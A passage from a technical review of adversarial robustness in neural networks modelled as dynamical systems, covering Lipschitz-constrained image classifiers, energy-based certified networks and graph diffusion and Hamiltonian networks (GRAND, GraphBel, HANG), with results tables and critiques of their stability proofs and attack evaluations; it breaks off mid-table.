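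*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops both the residual form and convolutions. Its network multiplies the features by orthogonal matrices, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions in the image, and takes the absolute value of some components. The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal during training, which made networks with one or two billion parameters practical. The paper's comparison of CIFAR-10 results is below. The last three rows are for networks trained with additional images from a generative model.

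| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, extra large | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| SLL, generated images | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
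| LipNeXt, 512M parameters, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

With the same number of parameters as the CPL network, SLL had 14 points more certified accuracy at the largest radius but five points less clean accuracy. Training with generated images raised SLL's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 12 points each, although this version was a smaller network in a different training setup. Data and training therefore seem to matter at least as much as the type of layer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt network certified 41.2% of images at 36/255 and had 57.0% clean accuracy.

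Hu and colleagues also note that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training. Under the energy argument, these layers can shrink distances, but after training they do so only slightly. This makes sense for a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, because any shrinking reduces the margin without improving the constant in the certificate. But near-orthogonality fits poorly with Meunier and colleagues' suggestion that CPL's true constant is well below 1.

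### What the radii cover and what the guarantee costs

The 81.7% certified accuracy is not directly comparable with the 73.71% robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network that led RobustBench in April 2026, because the two figures use different limits on the attacker. RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, 12 times the radius of 36/255 and four times the radius of 108/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of less than one brightness level per value, and 108/255 allows just under two. However, an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole 36/255 into a single value, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

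Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacked accuracy is an upper bound. Even with the same norm and radius, we could therefore conclude that one network is more robust than another only if its certified accuracy exceeded the other's attacked accuracy.

Meunier and colleagues' experiments allow one such comparison. When they replaced the safe step size with a fixed h = 1, which removed any useful bound on the Lipschitz constant, clean accuracy rose to 85.10%, more than six points above the largest certified network. But under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, accuracy was 61.45%, below the 64.4% guaranteed for the certified network. The constraint therefore lowered clean accuracy but raised robustness at this radius.

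The training loss involves a similar trade-off. In Meunier and colleagues' tests, training for a larger margin lowered clean accuracy but preserved more accuracy at large perturbations. LipNeXt's 92.7% clean accuracy shows that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be accurate on CIFAR-10, at least with hundreds of millions of parameters and generated images. However, it certifies only 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255.

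Some of the lost accuracy may come from functions that the layers cannot represent. Meunier and colleagues show that no stack of linear convex potential layers can represent certain linear maps with Lipschitz constant 1. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues that residual networks with ReLU and Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every function with that constant on a closed, bounded set, if the output is a single number. Whether this holds for several outputs, as in a classifier with ten scores, is an open question.

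*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) loosens the restriction by letting a block stretch distances first and shrink them afterwards. If the first flow stretches distances at a rate of at most L for time s, and the second contracts them at rate μ for time t, the block as a whole does not increase distances when Ls ≤ μt. For example, stretching at rate 1 for one unit of time requires contracting at rate 0.5 for at least two units. As with CPL, the numerical steps have to preserve the bound.

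### Inputs that act throughout the flow

In a CPL network, the attacker changes the starting state, and the flow then runs undisturbed. In LyaNet, the image affects the velocity, so a perturbation acts on the state throughout the flow. Suppose it changes the velocity by at most 0.1. If the flow only keeps distances from growing, the clean and attacked states may be 1.0 apart after ten units of time, and the gap can keep widening. If the flow contracts at rate 0.5, the gap never exceeds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The flow therefore has to contract at a definite rate to guarantee a bounded gap under a persistent perturbation.

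Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, calculate how strong a persistent input such a flow can tolerate. Their state follows

dz/dt = (J − R)∇H(z) + Gu,

where H is a learned energy, u is the external input and G determines how it enters. The skew-symmetric matrix J moves the state without changing its energy, and R, a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, acts as friction. All three matrices may depend on z. The energy changes at the rate

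dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

The first term is the energy lost to friction, and the second is the energy that the input supplies. The smallest input that can stop the energy from decreasing therefore has the size

ρ(z) = ∇HᵀR∇H / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖,

with the Euclidean norm for inputs measured by their Euclidean length. If Gᵀ∇H is zero, the input cannot change the energy at that state and ρ is infinite.

Betteti and colleagues certify a whole low-energy region by taking the smallest margin ρ on its boundary. No input below that size can push the state out of the region, however long it lasts. For dz/dt = −0.5z + u with H = ½‖z‖², the margin at a state is ρ = 0.5‖z‖. This equals 1 on the boundary of the region ‖z‖ ≤ 2, so a state that starts in the region stays there under every input of size up to 1.

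Friction alone does not guarantee a positive margin. If u is a torque on the damped pendulum from the first section, the energy changes at the rate −cp² + pu, and the margin is c|p|. This margin approaches zero near the turning points of the swing, so no region bounded by an energy level has a positive margin. For a region to have one, friction has to act in every direction in which the state could leave it.

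Finding the smallest ρ on a curved boundary can be hard, so Betteti and colleagues also derive a lower bound:

(weakest friction across the boundary × smallest slope of H) / strongest effect of the input across the boundary.

The energy H does not have to be convex, and each of its wells can have its own margin. In a test with two wells, the margin was smallest when the boundary passed close to the saddle between them, where the slope of H is zero.

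The experiments test the method on learning the behaviour of physical systems from data, not on image classification. The table compares it with an earlier energy-based network, portHNN-u. The errors are in each benchmark's own units, and the margins are normalised.

| System | Error, portHNN-u | Error, new network | Margin, portHNN-u | Margin, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverbox circuit | 47.821 | 0.422 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
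| Coupled electric drives | 0.217 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Double-well oscillator | 0.254 | 0.048 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.276 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The new network had larger margins and smaller errors on all four systems, though the best published errors on the first two were lower, at 0.293 and 0.054. After training on half-second recordings of a small drone, it predicted five seconds of flight with about a quarter of an unconstrained network's error and had a margin of 0.06. Betteti and colleagues caution that the certificates apply to the learned model and not automatically to the real drone.

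Using this margin in an image classifier would require making the clean image part of the flow, so that only the attacker's change counted against the margin. The protected region would also have to contain only states with the correct label, a condition that FI-ODE verifies directly on the boundary between classes.

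## Heat diffusion on graphs: GRAND and GraphBel

In graph neural networks, "diffusion" refers to the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads from hot places to cold ones, rather than to the generative diffusion models that produce images. Like the convex potential flows above, heat flow with symmetric edge weights descends a convex energy, so it cannot increase the distance between two states. But an attacker can also add or remove edges, which changes the flow.

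### What an attacker can change

Most tests use node classification. In Cora, a common test graph, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the network has to assign each paper to one of seven fields. The network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can affect how a node is classified without altering the node itself.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the network trains on a clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph that the network later classifies. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training.

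Attacks also differ in what they change. A modification attack alters the features of existing nodes or the edges between them. An injection attack only adds new nodes, whose features and edges the attacker chooses. Song, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, consider injection more realistic in a social network, where creating fake accounts is easier than breaking into real ones. Attackers are usually limited to a certain number of nodes and edges, and sometimes feature values are limited too. Many "black-box" graph attacks are transfer attacks.

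### GRAND and the two effects of smoothing

GRAND (graph neural diffusion), which Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GRAND*, moves the features xᵢ of each node towards those of its neighbours:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ), or dX/dt = (A − I)X for all nodes together.

The weight aᵢⱼ measures how similar linked nodes i and j are, and each node's weights add up to 1. The linear version fixes the weights at the start of the flow, while the nonlinear version recomputes them as the features change. *From Continuous Dynamics to Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that one Euler step of this equation corresponds to a layer of a graph attention network (GAT).

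The Dirichlet energy measures how much linked nodes differ. Zhao and colleagues define it for n nodes as

E = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², where j runs over the neighbours of i.

For two linked nodes with one feature each, E = (x₁ − x₂)², and the flow is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

The sum of the features stays constant, while their difference decays as e^(−2t) and the energy as e^(−4t). If the features start at 1 and −1, they reach 0.135 and −0.135 at T = 1, and the energy falls from 4 to 0.07.

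Suppose a node belongs to class 1 if its final feature is positive, and an attacker lowers the first node's initial feature, which starts at 1. Without diffusion, the attacker must lower it by 1 to change the node's class. With diffusion up to T = 1, the attacker must lower it by 1.76 if the neighbour also starts at 1, because diffusion from the neighbour raises the feature again. If the neighbour starts at −1, lowering it by 0.24 is enough. Retraining the classifier would not help much, since it applies the same rule to each node separately and cannot undo the mixing of features between nodes.

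Diffusion therefore protects a node when its neighbours share its class, but exposes it when they don't. Most of the tests below use Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, three graphs that Ngo and colleagues list as homophilous, meaning that edges mostly link nodes of the same class. An attacker who adds edges between classes makes a graph less homophilous, and so makes diffusion less useful.

When the flow runs long enough on a connected graph with fixed weights, all nodes end up with the same features, which is called over-smoothing. Chamberlain and colleagues found that GRAND kept its accuracy as they made it deeper, while a graph convolutional network (GCN) lost half its accuracy after four layers. They explain that learned weights can nearly disconnect the graph, so that each part settles at its own value. That would keep the classes apart unless an attacker reconnects the parts.

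### When GRAND is stable

Chamberlain and colleagues prove that no feature leaves the range of the starting values. The largest value in the graph cannot rise, because its node moves towards an average of values no larger than its own, and likewise the smallest cannot fall.

With fixed weights, this also limits the effect of an attack on the features. The difference between the clean and attacked states satisfies the same equation, so the largest change at any node never grows. In the nonlinear version, a perturbation also changes the weights, so the difference no longer satisfies the equation. The proof then shows that the features stay bounded, but not that two trajectories stay close together.

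Zhao and colleagues study the more general flow dX/dt = (A − αI)X, in which α = 1 gives GRAND. Their conditions are:

- With fixed weights, GRAND is Lyapunov stable if every node can reach every other along the edges. For α > 1, the flow is asymptotically stable without that assumption.
- With changing weights, the flow is Lyapunov stable for α = 1 and asymptotically stable for α > 1, provided that the columns of A as well as its rows add up to 1.

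The second result does not cover the nonlinear GRAND network as published, because only the rows of its attention matrix sum to 1. Asymptotic stability with α > 1 also does little for robustness, because with fixed weights, raising α above 1 only multiplies every feature by the same factor, e^(−(α−1)t).

For α = 1, Zhao and colleagues also prove a limited form of asymptotic stability when the weight matrix is fixed and each of its columns sums to 1. The total of each feature over all nodes then stays constant, so they have to assume that the attacker doesn't change it. In the two-node example, if one node's feature is lowered by 0.2, both nodes eventually end up 0.1 lower and stay there. A perturbation dies out only if it raises one node as much as it lowers the other.

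### The bound for changed edges

Song and colleagues ask what happens when the attacker changes the edges instead. They write the heat equation as

dφ/dt = −Δφ, with Δ = D^(−1/2)(D − W)D^(−1/2),

where φ holds the node features, W the edge weights and D the degree of each node, which is the total weight of its edges. The matrix Δ is the normalised graph Laplacian. If the attack changes it to Δ̃ and the features to φ̃, their proof gives

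‖φ(t) − φ̃(t)‖ ≤ t‖Δ − Δ̃‖ · ‖e^(−tΔ)‖ · e^(t‖Δ − Δ̃‖) · ‖φ(0)‖.

"On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations" concludes that a small change ε in the edge weights changes the features by an amount proportional to ε. Intuitively, the heat that reaches a node is an average over all the paths it could have taken, and changing an edge affects only the paths that use it.

The proof assumes that the weights do not depend on the features, that every node has at least one edge before and after the attack, and that ε is small. It also assumes that Δ is positive definite, which would make ‖e^(−tΔ)‖ decay exponentially and the attacker's effect eventually vanish. But a graph Laplacian is never positive definite, because every graph has a nonzero distribution of heat that diffusion leaves unchanged.

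A four-node graph shows the consequence. Two linked nodes have the feature 1, and a separate linked pair has the feature −1. Linked nodes have equal features, so diffusion leaves them unchanged. If the attacker then links one node from each pair, their features shrink to 0.51 and −0.51 by t = 1 and to 0.07 and −0.07 by t = 5. The gap between the clean and attacked results grows with time instead of vanishing.

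A weaker bound does hold. Neither flow can lengthen the vector of features, and at any moment their velocities differ by at most ‖Δ − Δ̃‖ · ‖φ(0)‖ beyond what the attacked flow itself would damp. The gap is therefore at most

t · ‖Δ − Δ̃‖ · ‖φ(0)‖.

In the four-node graph, the bound at t = 1 is 1.27, compared with an actual change of 0.83. The bound is much smaller for well-connected nodes. A new edge between two nodes with 100 neighbours each adds an entry of only about 0.01 to Δ, compared with 0.5 for an edge between the pairs above. This fits Ngo and colleagues' observation that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack.

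Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of flow. They study graphs whose structure differs between training and use, without an attacker. Their upper limit on the additional error grows exponentially with the change in structure, though the error itself may grow more slowly. Their alternative lets every node exchange information with every other through weights that do not depend on the observed edges, and adds the edges as a separate term.

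### GraphBel

Heat flow smooths most strongly where neighbours differ most, which includes the borders between classes. Song and colleagues replaced it with Beltrami flow, a method from image processing that smooths noise while preserving sharp edges in a picture. Later papers call the resulting network GraphBel. Its equation is

dZ/dt = (A(Z) ⊙ B(Z) − Ψ(Z))Z,

where Z holds the node features, A is attention as in GRAND, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and Ψ holds the row sums of A ⊙ B. The entries of B depend on how much each node differs from its surroundings. A neighbour that resembles its own neighbours gets more weight than one that does not. An injected node with unusual features would probably get little. GraphBel also limits the size of the matrices that compute the attention.

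Song and colleagues tested it with SPEIT and TDGIA, two evasion attacks that inject nodes. They computed both attacks on a GCN and then transferred them to the models being tested. The attacker could add up to 50 nodes and 50 edges on Cora and Citeseer, and up to 300 of each on PubMed. The test nodes were those with the fewest neighbours, which are the easiest to attack. In the table, "plain heat" gives all edges equal weight, and GNNGuard is a defence that removes suspicious edges.

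| Graph and attack | GAT | Plain heat | GRAND | GraphBel | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 79.74% | 78.86% | 74.89% | 75.93% | 79.44% |
| Cora, SPEIT | 38.10% | 38.66% | 55.67% | 61.87% | 78.50% |
| Cora, TDGIA | 35.64% | 60.26% | 59.55% | 62.84% | 78.92% |
| Citeseer, none | 69.81% | 69.47% | 69.45% | 70.14% | 69.69% |
| Citeseer, SPEIT | 26.00% | 22.95% | 39.94% | 66.46% | 69.72% |
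| Citeseer, TDGIA | 19.63% | 52.42% | 54.92% | 65.77% | 69.50% |
| PubMed, none | 84.91% | 86.31% | 88.89% | 86.94% | 84.80% |
| PubMed, SPEIT | 40.94% | 40.77% | 39.39% | 86.66% | 84.36% |
| PubMed, TDGIA | 39.78% | 42.63% | 63.91% | 85.56% | 84.00% |

GraphBel did far better than GAT under every attack, although GNNGuard beat it on Cora and Citeseer. Song and colleagues took the results as support for their bound. But the bound covers plain heat flow, which did about as well as GAT under SPEIT on Cora and PubMed and slightly worse on Citeseer. The bound also applies only to two graphs with the same nodes, so it does not cover node injection. GraphBel's advantage must therefore come mostly from how it weights neighbours.

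On PubMed, SPEIT changed the accuracy of two ordinary graph networks, GIN and APPNP, by less than 0.1 points. The PubMed figures are therefore weaker evidence than they look, since a model needed no defence to resist this attack.

White-box versions of the attacks lowered GraphBel's accuracy on Cora to 48.95% under SPEIT and 52.61% under TDGIA. GAT's accuracy fell to 19.18% and 7.99%. GNNGuard's accuracy under white-box SPEIT was 80.22%, slightly higher than under the transferred attack or with no attack. An attack with full access to the network should lower accuracy more than a transferred one, so this attack probably did not account for how GNNGuard removes edges.

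In a separate modification test on Cora, the attacker flipped edges at random and then optimised changes to node features, whose values lie between about −1 and 1. With 80% of nodes and edges changed, GraphBel kept 72.31% accuracy when each feature could change by up to 0.01, but only 40.30% when the limit was 0.1. Song and colleagues concluded that GraphBel is more robust to changes in edges than in features. However, random flips are weak evidence of robustness to edge changes chosen to cause errors, and they may have little effect on a network simply because it relies on the features.

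### Flows with memory

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics*, changed the left side of the equation. An ordinary derivative depends only on what the state is doing now. They used the Caputo derivative of order β, which for β between 0 and 1 is

D^β x(t) = (1/Γ(1 − β)) · ∫ (t − s)^(−β) · x′(s) ds, taken from 0 to t.

This is a weighted sum of all past rates of change, with older ones counting for less. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At β = 1 the equation becomes an ordinary differential equation. The fractional version of GRAND is D^β X = (A − I)X, and it adds no trainable parameters.

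If the flow's Lipschitz constant is L and the attacker changes the starting features by ε, the final features change by at most a constant times

ε · E_β(L·T^β), with E_β(z) = Σⱼ z^j / Γ(jβ + 1).

E_β is the Mittag-Leffler function. At β = 1 it is the exponential function, and the bound becomes Grönwall's inequality. A bound of the same form covers small changes to the edges. Kang and colleagues prove that a smaller β tightens the bound if L is below 1 and T is large enough. With L = 0.5 and T = 10, for example, E_β falls from 148 at β = 1 to 24 at β = 0.5.

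When L is above 1, the effect can reverse. With L = 2 and T = 10, the same change in β raises the value from about 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁷. L always exceeds 1 for GRAND with fixed weights on a graph where no node links to itself. The eigenvalues of I − A then add up to the number of nodes n, and since one of them is zero, the other n − 1 average more than 1. The theorem therefore does not explain why memory would help GRAND in this basic case.

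A likelier reason is that fractional flows smooth more slowly. Kang and colleagues note that they converge much more slowly than ordinary flows, which reduces over-smoothing. In the two-node example, the difference between the nodes at T = 1 is 26% of its starting value with β = 0.5, compared with 14% for the ordinary flow. At T = 10 it is still 9% with β = 0.5, but only two billionths of its starting value for the ordinary flow. At T = 1, the fractional flow raises the change an attacker needs from 0.24 to 0.41 when the neighbour belongs to the other class, but lowers it slightly, from 1.76 to 1.59, when the neighbour belongs to the same class.

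Kang and colleagues tested the networks with Metattack, a poisoning attack that changed up to 25% of the edges, and with several injection attacks at test time. The table gives results for Metattack at 25% and for an injection attack, computed on another network, that places nodes at random and optimises their features with PGD.

| Graph and attack | GRAND | Fractional GRAND | GraphBel | Fractional GraphBel |
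|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 55.26% | 64.47% | 62.31% | 67.63% |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 60.15% | 65.46% | 61.24% | 64.60% |
| PubMed, Metattack | 83.66% | 86.47% | 85.07% | 86.11% |
| Cora, injection | 36.80% | 56.38% | 63.93% | 69.50% |
| Citeseer, injection | 42.20% | 61.26% | 47.73% | 60.78% |
| PubMed, injection | 44.61% | 59.62% | 67.81% | 82.09% |

Memory raised accuracy in every row, by up to 19.6 points. Accuracy under injection also fell steadily as β increased towards 1. GraphCON, which treats nodes as coupled oscillators, gained even more from memory in white-box injection tests on a graph of Amazon products bought together. Its accuracy rose from 13.11% to 71.64% under the PGD attack and from 4.33% to 66.35% under TDGIA. The white-box tests also revealed weaknesses that the transferred attack had not. Under PGD on the same graph, fractional GRAND's accuracy fell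 from 89.90% to 75.29%.

### The missing adaptive tests

The Metattack graphs came ready-made from a software library, so they were not tailored to any of these flows. Most of the injection attacks were transfer attacks, designed against other models. In Zhao and colleagues' later tests, GRAND and GraphBel often did little better than ordinary graph networks and much worse than networks that conserve energy.

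Researchers who work on graphs have been slower than those who work on images to test defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and found that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked network could completely distort the results. They did not test attacks designed to defeat a particular defence's mechanism.

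*RGDM* (2026) includes such a test, but for generative diffusion. Its defence generates synthetic graph structures and adds them to the training data of another defence, SG-GSR. When the attacker knew this and used Metattack on the combined graph, changing 25% of the edges, the synthetic structures still improved SG-GSR's result on Citeseer by 3.9%.

No comparable test of GRAND, GraphBel or their fractional versions appears to have been published. An adaptive attacker could target GraphBel by giving each injected node features close to those of its new neighbours, so that the weighting in B does not suppress it, and then optimising the small remaining differences using gradients through the solver. Against any of these models, the attacker could also keep the trained encoder and classifier, replace the flow with a few ordinary attention layers, and transfer perturbations computed on this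 substitute to the original model. Croce and colleagues bypassed SODEF's ODE block in a similar way.

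## HANG: graph networks that conserve energy

GRAND and GraphBel make linked nodes more alike as the flow runs, and even nodes of different classes can become indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues blamed this for the two networks' weakness under attack, and used the linear counterexample discussed earlier to show that stability alone doesn't make a network robust. They proposed HANG (Hamiltonian graph diffusion), a graph network whose flow keeps a learned energy constant. HANG resisted injected nodes far better than the diffusion networks. However, most of the attacks were computed on a different network, and the experiments don't show that energy conservation caused this result.

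### Positions, momenta and a learned energy

A linear layer turns the raw features of each node into two vectors, a position and a momentum. In the experiments, the two start out equal. If q holds the positions of all nodes and p holds their momenta, a learned function H(q, p) gives the whole graph a single energy, and the state follows Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

At time T the classifier reads only the positions. The energy stays constant because

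dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · dq/dt + ∂H/∂p · dp/dt

= ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0.

This works for any differentiable H, so no choice of weights can break conservation in the exact flow. Plain HANG computes H with two graph convolutional layers, G₁ and G₂, which produce one number per node. The energy is the Euclidean length of that list:

H = ‖G₂(tanh(G₁(q, p)))‖₂.

Zhao and colleagues also state that conservation keeps HANG's features bounded. Their theorem requires H to grow without limit as the features do, but this H is bounded because tanh stays between −1 and 1. A single isolated node with H = |tanh p| is a counterexample. If its momentum starts at 1, the momentum stays at 1 and H at 0.76, while the position increases by 0.42 per unit of time forever.

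### GraphCON and what conservation leaves free

GraphCON, an earlier graph flow, also gives each node two vectors. It treats nodes as oscillators:

dX/dt = Y,  dY/dt = σ(F(X, t)) − γX − αY,

where F couples linked nodes, σ is an activation function and α is a friction constant. *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2022) describes the general system as damped. It conserves energy only in special cases, such as when σ does nothing, F(X) = AX with a fixed symmetric matrix A, and α = 0. The conserved quantity is then

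½‖Y‖² + ½ · trace(Xᵀ(γI − A)X).

Zhao and colleagues call this quantity the Dirichlet energy. With γ = 1 and weights that sum to 1 at each node, the second term is a weighted Dirichlet energy, but only the sum of both terms stays constant. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that GraphCON is a case of HANG with H equal to the Dirichlet energy of q. With that H, ∂H/∂p would be zero and the positions would never move, so H must include the first term.

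The two linked nodes from the previous section start at 1 and −1. Under GRAND's diffusion, the gap between them decays steadily. Under conservative GraphCON with γ = 1 and no initial momentum, the gap follows 2cos(√2·t), so the nodes have identical features at t ≈ 1.11 and have swapped values by t ≈ 2.22. Conservation stops them from merging permanently, but a classifier that reads the positions at t ≈ 1.11 could not tell them apart.

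Zhao and colleagues argue that a constant energy preserves the distances between nodes with different features and absorbs local perturbations. The example contradicts the first claim, and the second is doubtful because H is one number for the whole graph. With 64 position and 64 momentum components for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, the state has about 347,000 components, and conservation imposes a single equation on them. An attacker who changes the features usually changes the starting value of H. Adding nodes or edges changes the function H itself, so the clean and attacked flows conserve different quantities.

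### HANG-quad: stability without friction

HANG-quad uses a more restricted energy:

H = T(q, p) + U(q), with T = Σₖ pₖᵀ(AAᵀ + ηI)pₖ and U = ‖sin(g(q))‖₂.

Here A is an adjacency or attention matrix, η is a small positive number and g is a graph attention layer. T corresponds to kinetic energy and is positive whenever any node has momentum, while U corresponds to potential energy.

By the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem, such a system is Lyapunov stable at rest wherever U has a strict local minimum. H is lower there than at any nearby state, because any momentum raises T and any displacement raises U. On a small sphere around the equilibrium, H is therefore at least some positive amount m above its value at the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium has less than m of additional energy, and since its energy never changes, it cannot reach the sphere. A perturbation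 can still persist as an oscillation, as it does in the frictionless pendulum.

If U had only one minimum, as U = ‖q‖ does, stability would help classification little, for the reason Zhao and colleagues gave against diffusion. They chose the sine so that U could have many minima, or wells. In one dimension, H = p² + |sin q| has a well at every multiple of π, with barriers of height 1 between them. If momentum and position start equal, as in the experiments, a state that starts at q = 0.6 has energy 0.92 and cannot leave the well around 0. A state that starts at q = 0.7 has energy 1.13, crosses the barrier and is in the next well by T = 3. The wells can therefore keep a perturbed state from leaving only if its energy stays below the barrier.

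However, the learned potential U may not have strict minima. Suppose the attention layer gives two linked nodes the average of their positions before the sine is applied. Raising one position and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves U unchanged, so no force pulls the nodes back, and any momentum in that direction carries them apart forever. The theorem therefore applies to a trained HANG-quad only if its attention layer creates no such flat directions in U, which Zhao and colleagues do not check.

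### Accuracy on attacked graphs

Zhao and colleagues computed the main injection attacks on a surrogate network and transferred them to the models being tested. On Cora, the attacker could add at most 60 nodes and 20 edges. The edge limit probably applies to each node, since 20 edges in total could not connect all 60 nodes to the graph. In the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph, which has 169,343 papers in 40 classes, the attacker targeted selected papers. GraphBel ran out of memory on this graph.

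| Graph and attack | HANG | HANG-quad | GraphCON | GraphBel | GRAND | GAT | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 87.13% | 79.68% | 86.27% | 86.13% | 87.53% | 87.58% | 88.31% |
| Cora, PGD | 78.37% | 79.05% | 42.81% | 40.04% | 39.65% | 38.27% | 35.83% |
| Cora, TDGIA | 79.76% | 79.54% | 43.00% | 39.10% | 41.77% | 39.39% | 33.05% |
| PubMed, none | 89.93% | 88.10% | 88.78% | 86.97% | 88.44% | 87.41% | 88.46% |
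| PubMed, PGD | 81.81% | 87.69% | 45.06% | 46.06% | 44.61% | 48.94% | 39.03% |
| ogbn-arxiv, PGD | 58.32% | 52.95% | 53.48% | – | 45.07% | 52.75% | 29.76% |
| ogbn-arxiv, TDGIA | 66.36% | 61.93% | 29.77% | – | 22.69% | 17.76% | 28.43% |

On Cora, both Hamiltonian networks were about twice as accurate as the others under attack. GRAND was barely more accurate than GAT. HANG-quad lost less than one percentage point under either attack, but its clean accuracy was more than seven points below HANG's. On ogbn-arxiv, the Hamiltonian networks' advantage depended on the attack. Under PGD, HANG led GAT by less than six points, and HANG-quad barely led GAT.

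GraphCON's 42.81% on Cora shows that giving each node a position and a velocity isn't enough to make a graph network robust. The result is little evidence of whether conserving energy helps, because GraphCON doesn't generally conserve energy when its activation function is nonlinear.

The figures for the other flows vary between studies. In a later paper on flows with memory, which shares several authors with the HANG paper, Kang and colleagues reported 63.93% accuracy for GraphBel on Cora under the same type of PGD injection. That is 24 points higher than the figure here, although GraphBel's clean accuracy was seven points lower. Some of HANG's lead over GraphBel may therefore depend on details of training or of the attack.

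The poisoning results are more mixed. Polblogs is a network of links between American political blogs, which the classifier has to sort into two political camps. The table shows accuracy after Metattack altered a share of the edges before training. Pro-GNN is a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph.

| Edges altered | HANG | HANG-quad | GraphCON | GRAND | GAT | GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
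| 0% | 94.77% | 94.63% | 93.14% | 95.57% | 95.35% | 95.69% | 93.20% |
| 5% | 80.19% | 94.38% | 70.24% | 77.58% | 83.69% | 73.07% | 93.29% |
| 10% | 74.92% | 92.46% | 71.87% | 77.99% | 76.32% | 70.72% | 89.42% |
| 20% | 66.27% | 89.19% | 60.46% | 69.14% | 51.50% | 51.27% | 79.56% |
| 25% | 65.80% | 86.89% | 58.67% | 67.65% | 51.19% | 49.23% | 63.18% |

Plain HANG did slightly worse than GRAND at every attack strength from 10% up, so conserving energy gave it no advantage over dissipating energy. HANG-quad had the highest accuracy at every attack strength. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its Lyapunov stability, but HANG-quad also differs from HANG in its attention layer and its sine function. Stability theorems also do not directly cover poisoning, because training on the altered graph changes the network's weights.

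On PubMed, every graph flow scored between 83% and 87% with 25% of the edges altered. HANG scored 85.06% and GraphBel 85.07%, so this test doesn't separate conservative from dissipative flows.

### White-box attacks and larger budgets

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues computed the injection attacks directly on each network.

| Graph and white-box attack | HANG | HANG-quad | GraphCON | GraphBel | GRAND |
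|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, PGD | 67.69% | 78.04% | 42.09% | 37.16% | 36.02% |
| Cora, TDGIA | 64.54% | 77.35% | 19.01% | 15.46% | 14.72% |
| Citeseer, PGD | 67.54% | 72.21% | 42.78% | 32.24% | 38.57% |
| PubMed, PGD | 68.62% | 87.64% | 36.86% | 39.34% | 39.52% |
| PubMed, TDGIA | 69.56% | 87.91% | 31.49% | 30.15% | 36.19% |

HANG scored 11 to 15 points lower on Cora and 13 to 17 points lower on PubMed under white-box attacks than under transfer attacks, but still scored far higher than the dissipative flows. GCN's white-box and transfer figures are identical, which suggests that the surrogate used for the transfer attacks was a GCN.

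HANG-quad's results are suspicious because some white-box attacks did less damage than transferred ones. On Citeseer, its accuracy was 71.85% on the clean graph, 71.07% under transferred PGD and 72.21% under white-box PGD. On PubMed, white-box TDGIA also did slightly less damage than transferred TDGIA. These differences are within the variation between runs, but full access to the network should have helped the attacker. The sine function could be part of the problem. Its slope changes sign repeatedly as its input grows, so a gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

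The paper doesn't explain how the attack gradients passed through the solver. HANG uses a few fixed steps, so adaptive step sizes cannot have interfered with the attack as they did with SONet. But the velocity in a Hamiltonian flow is a derivative of H, so backpropagating through it requires second derivatives. An injected node affects other nodes only through their velocities. If the software dropped the second derivatives, the attacker would get no gradient for the injected features. The additional damage to plain HANG suggests that its gradients did reach the attacker, but HANG-quad's results don't provide similar evidence.

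A test with larger attack budgets exposed a weakness that had not appeared under the white-box attacks. The table shows accuracy on Cora under transferred attacks. MetaGIA optimises both the edges and the features of the injected nodes.

| Limits on nodes and edges | HANG, PGD | HANG-quad, PGD | HANG, MetaGIA | HANG-quad, MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
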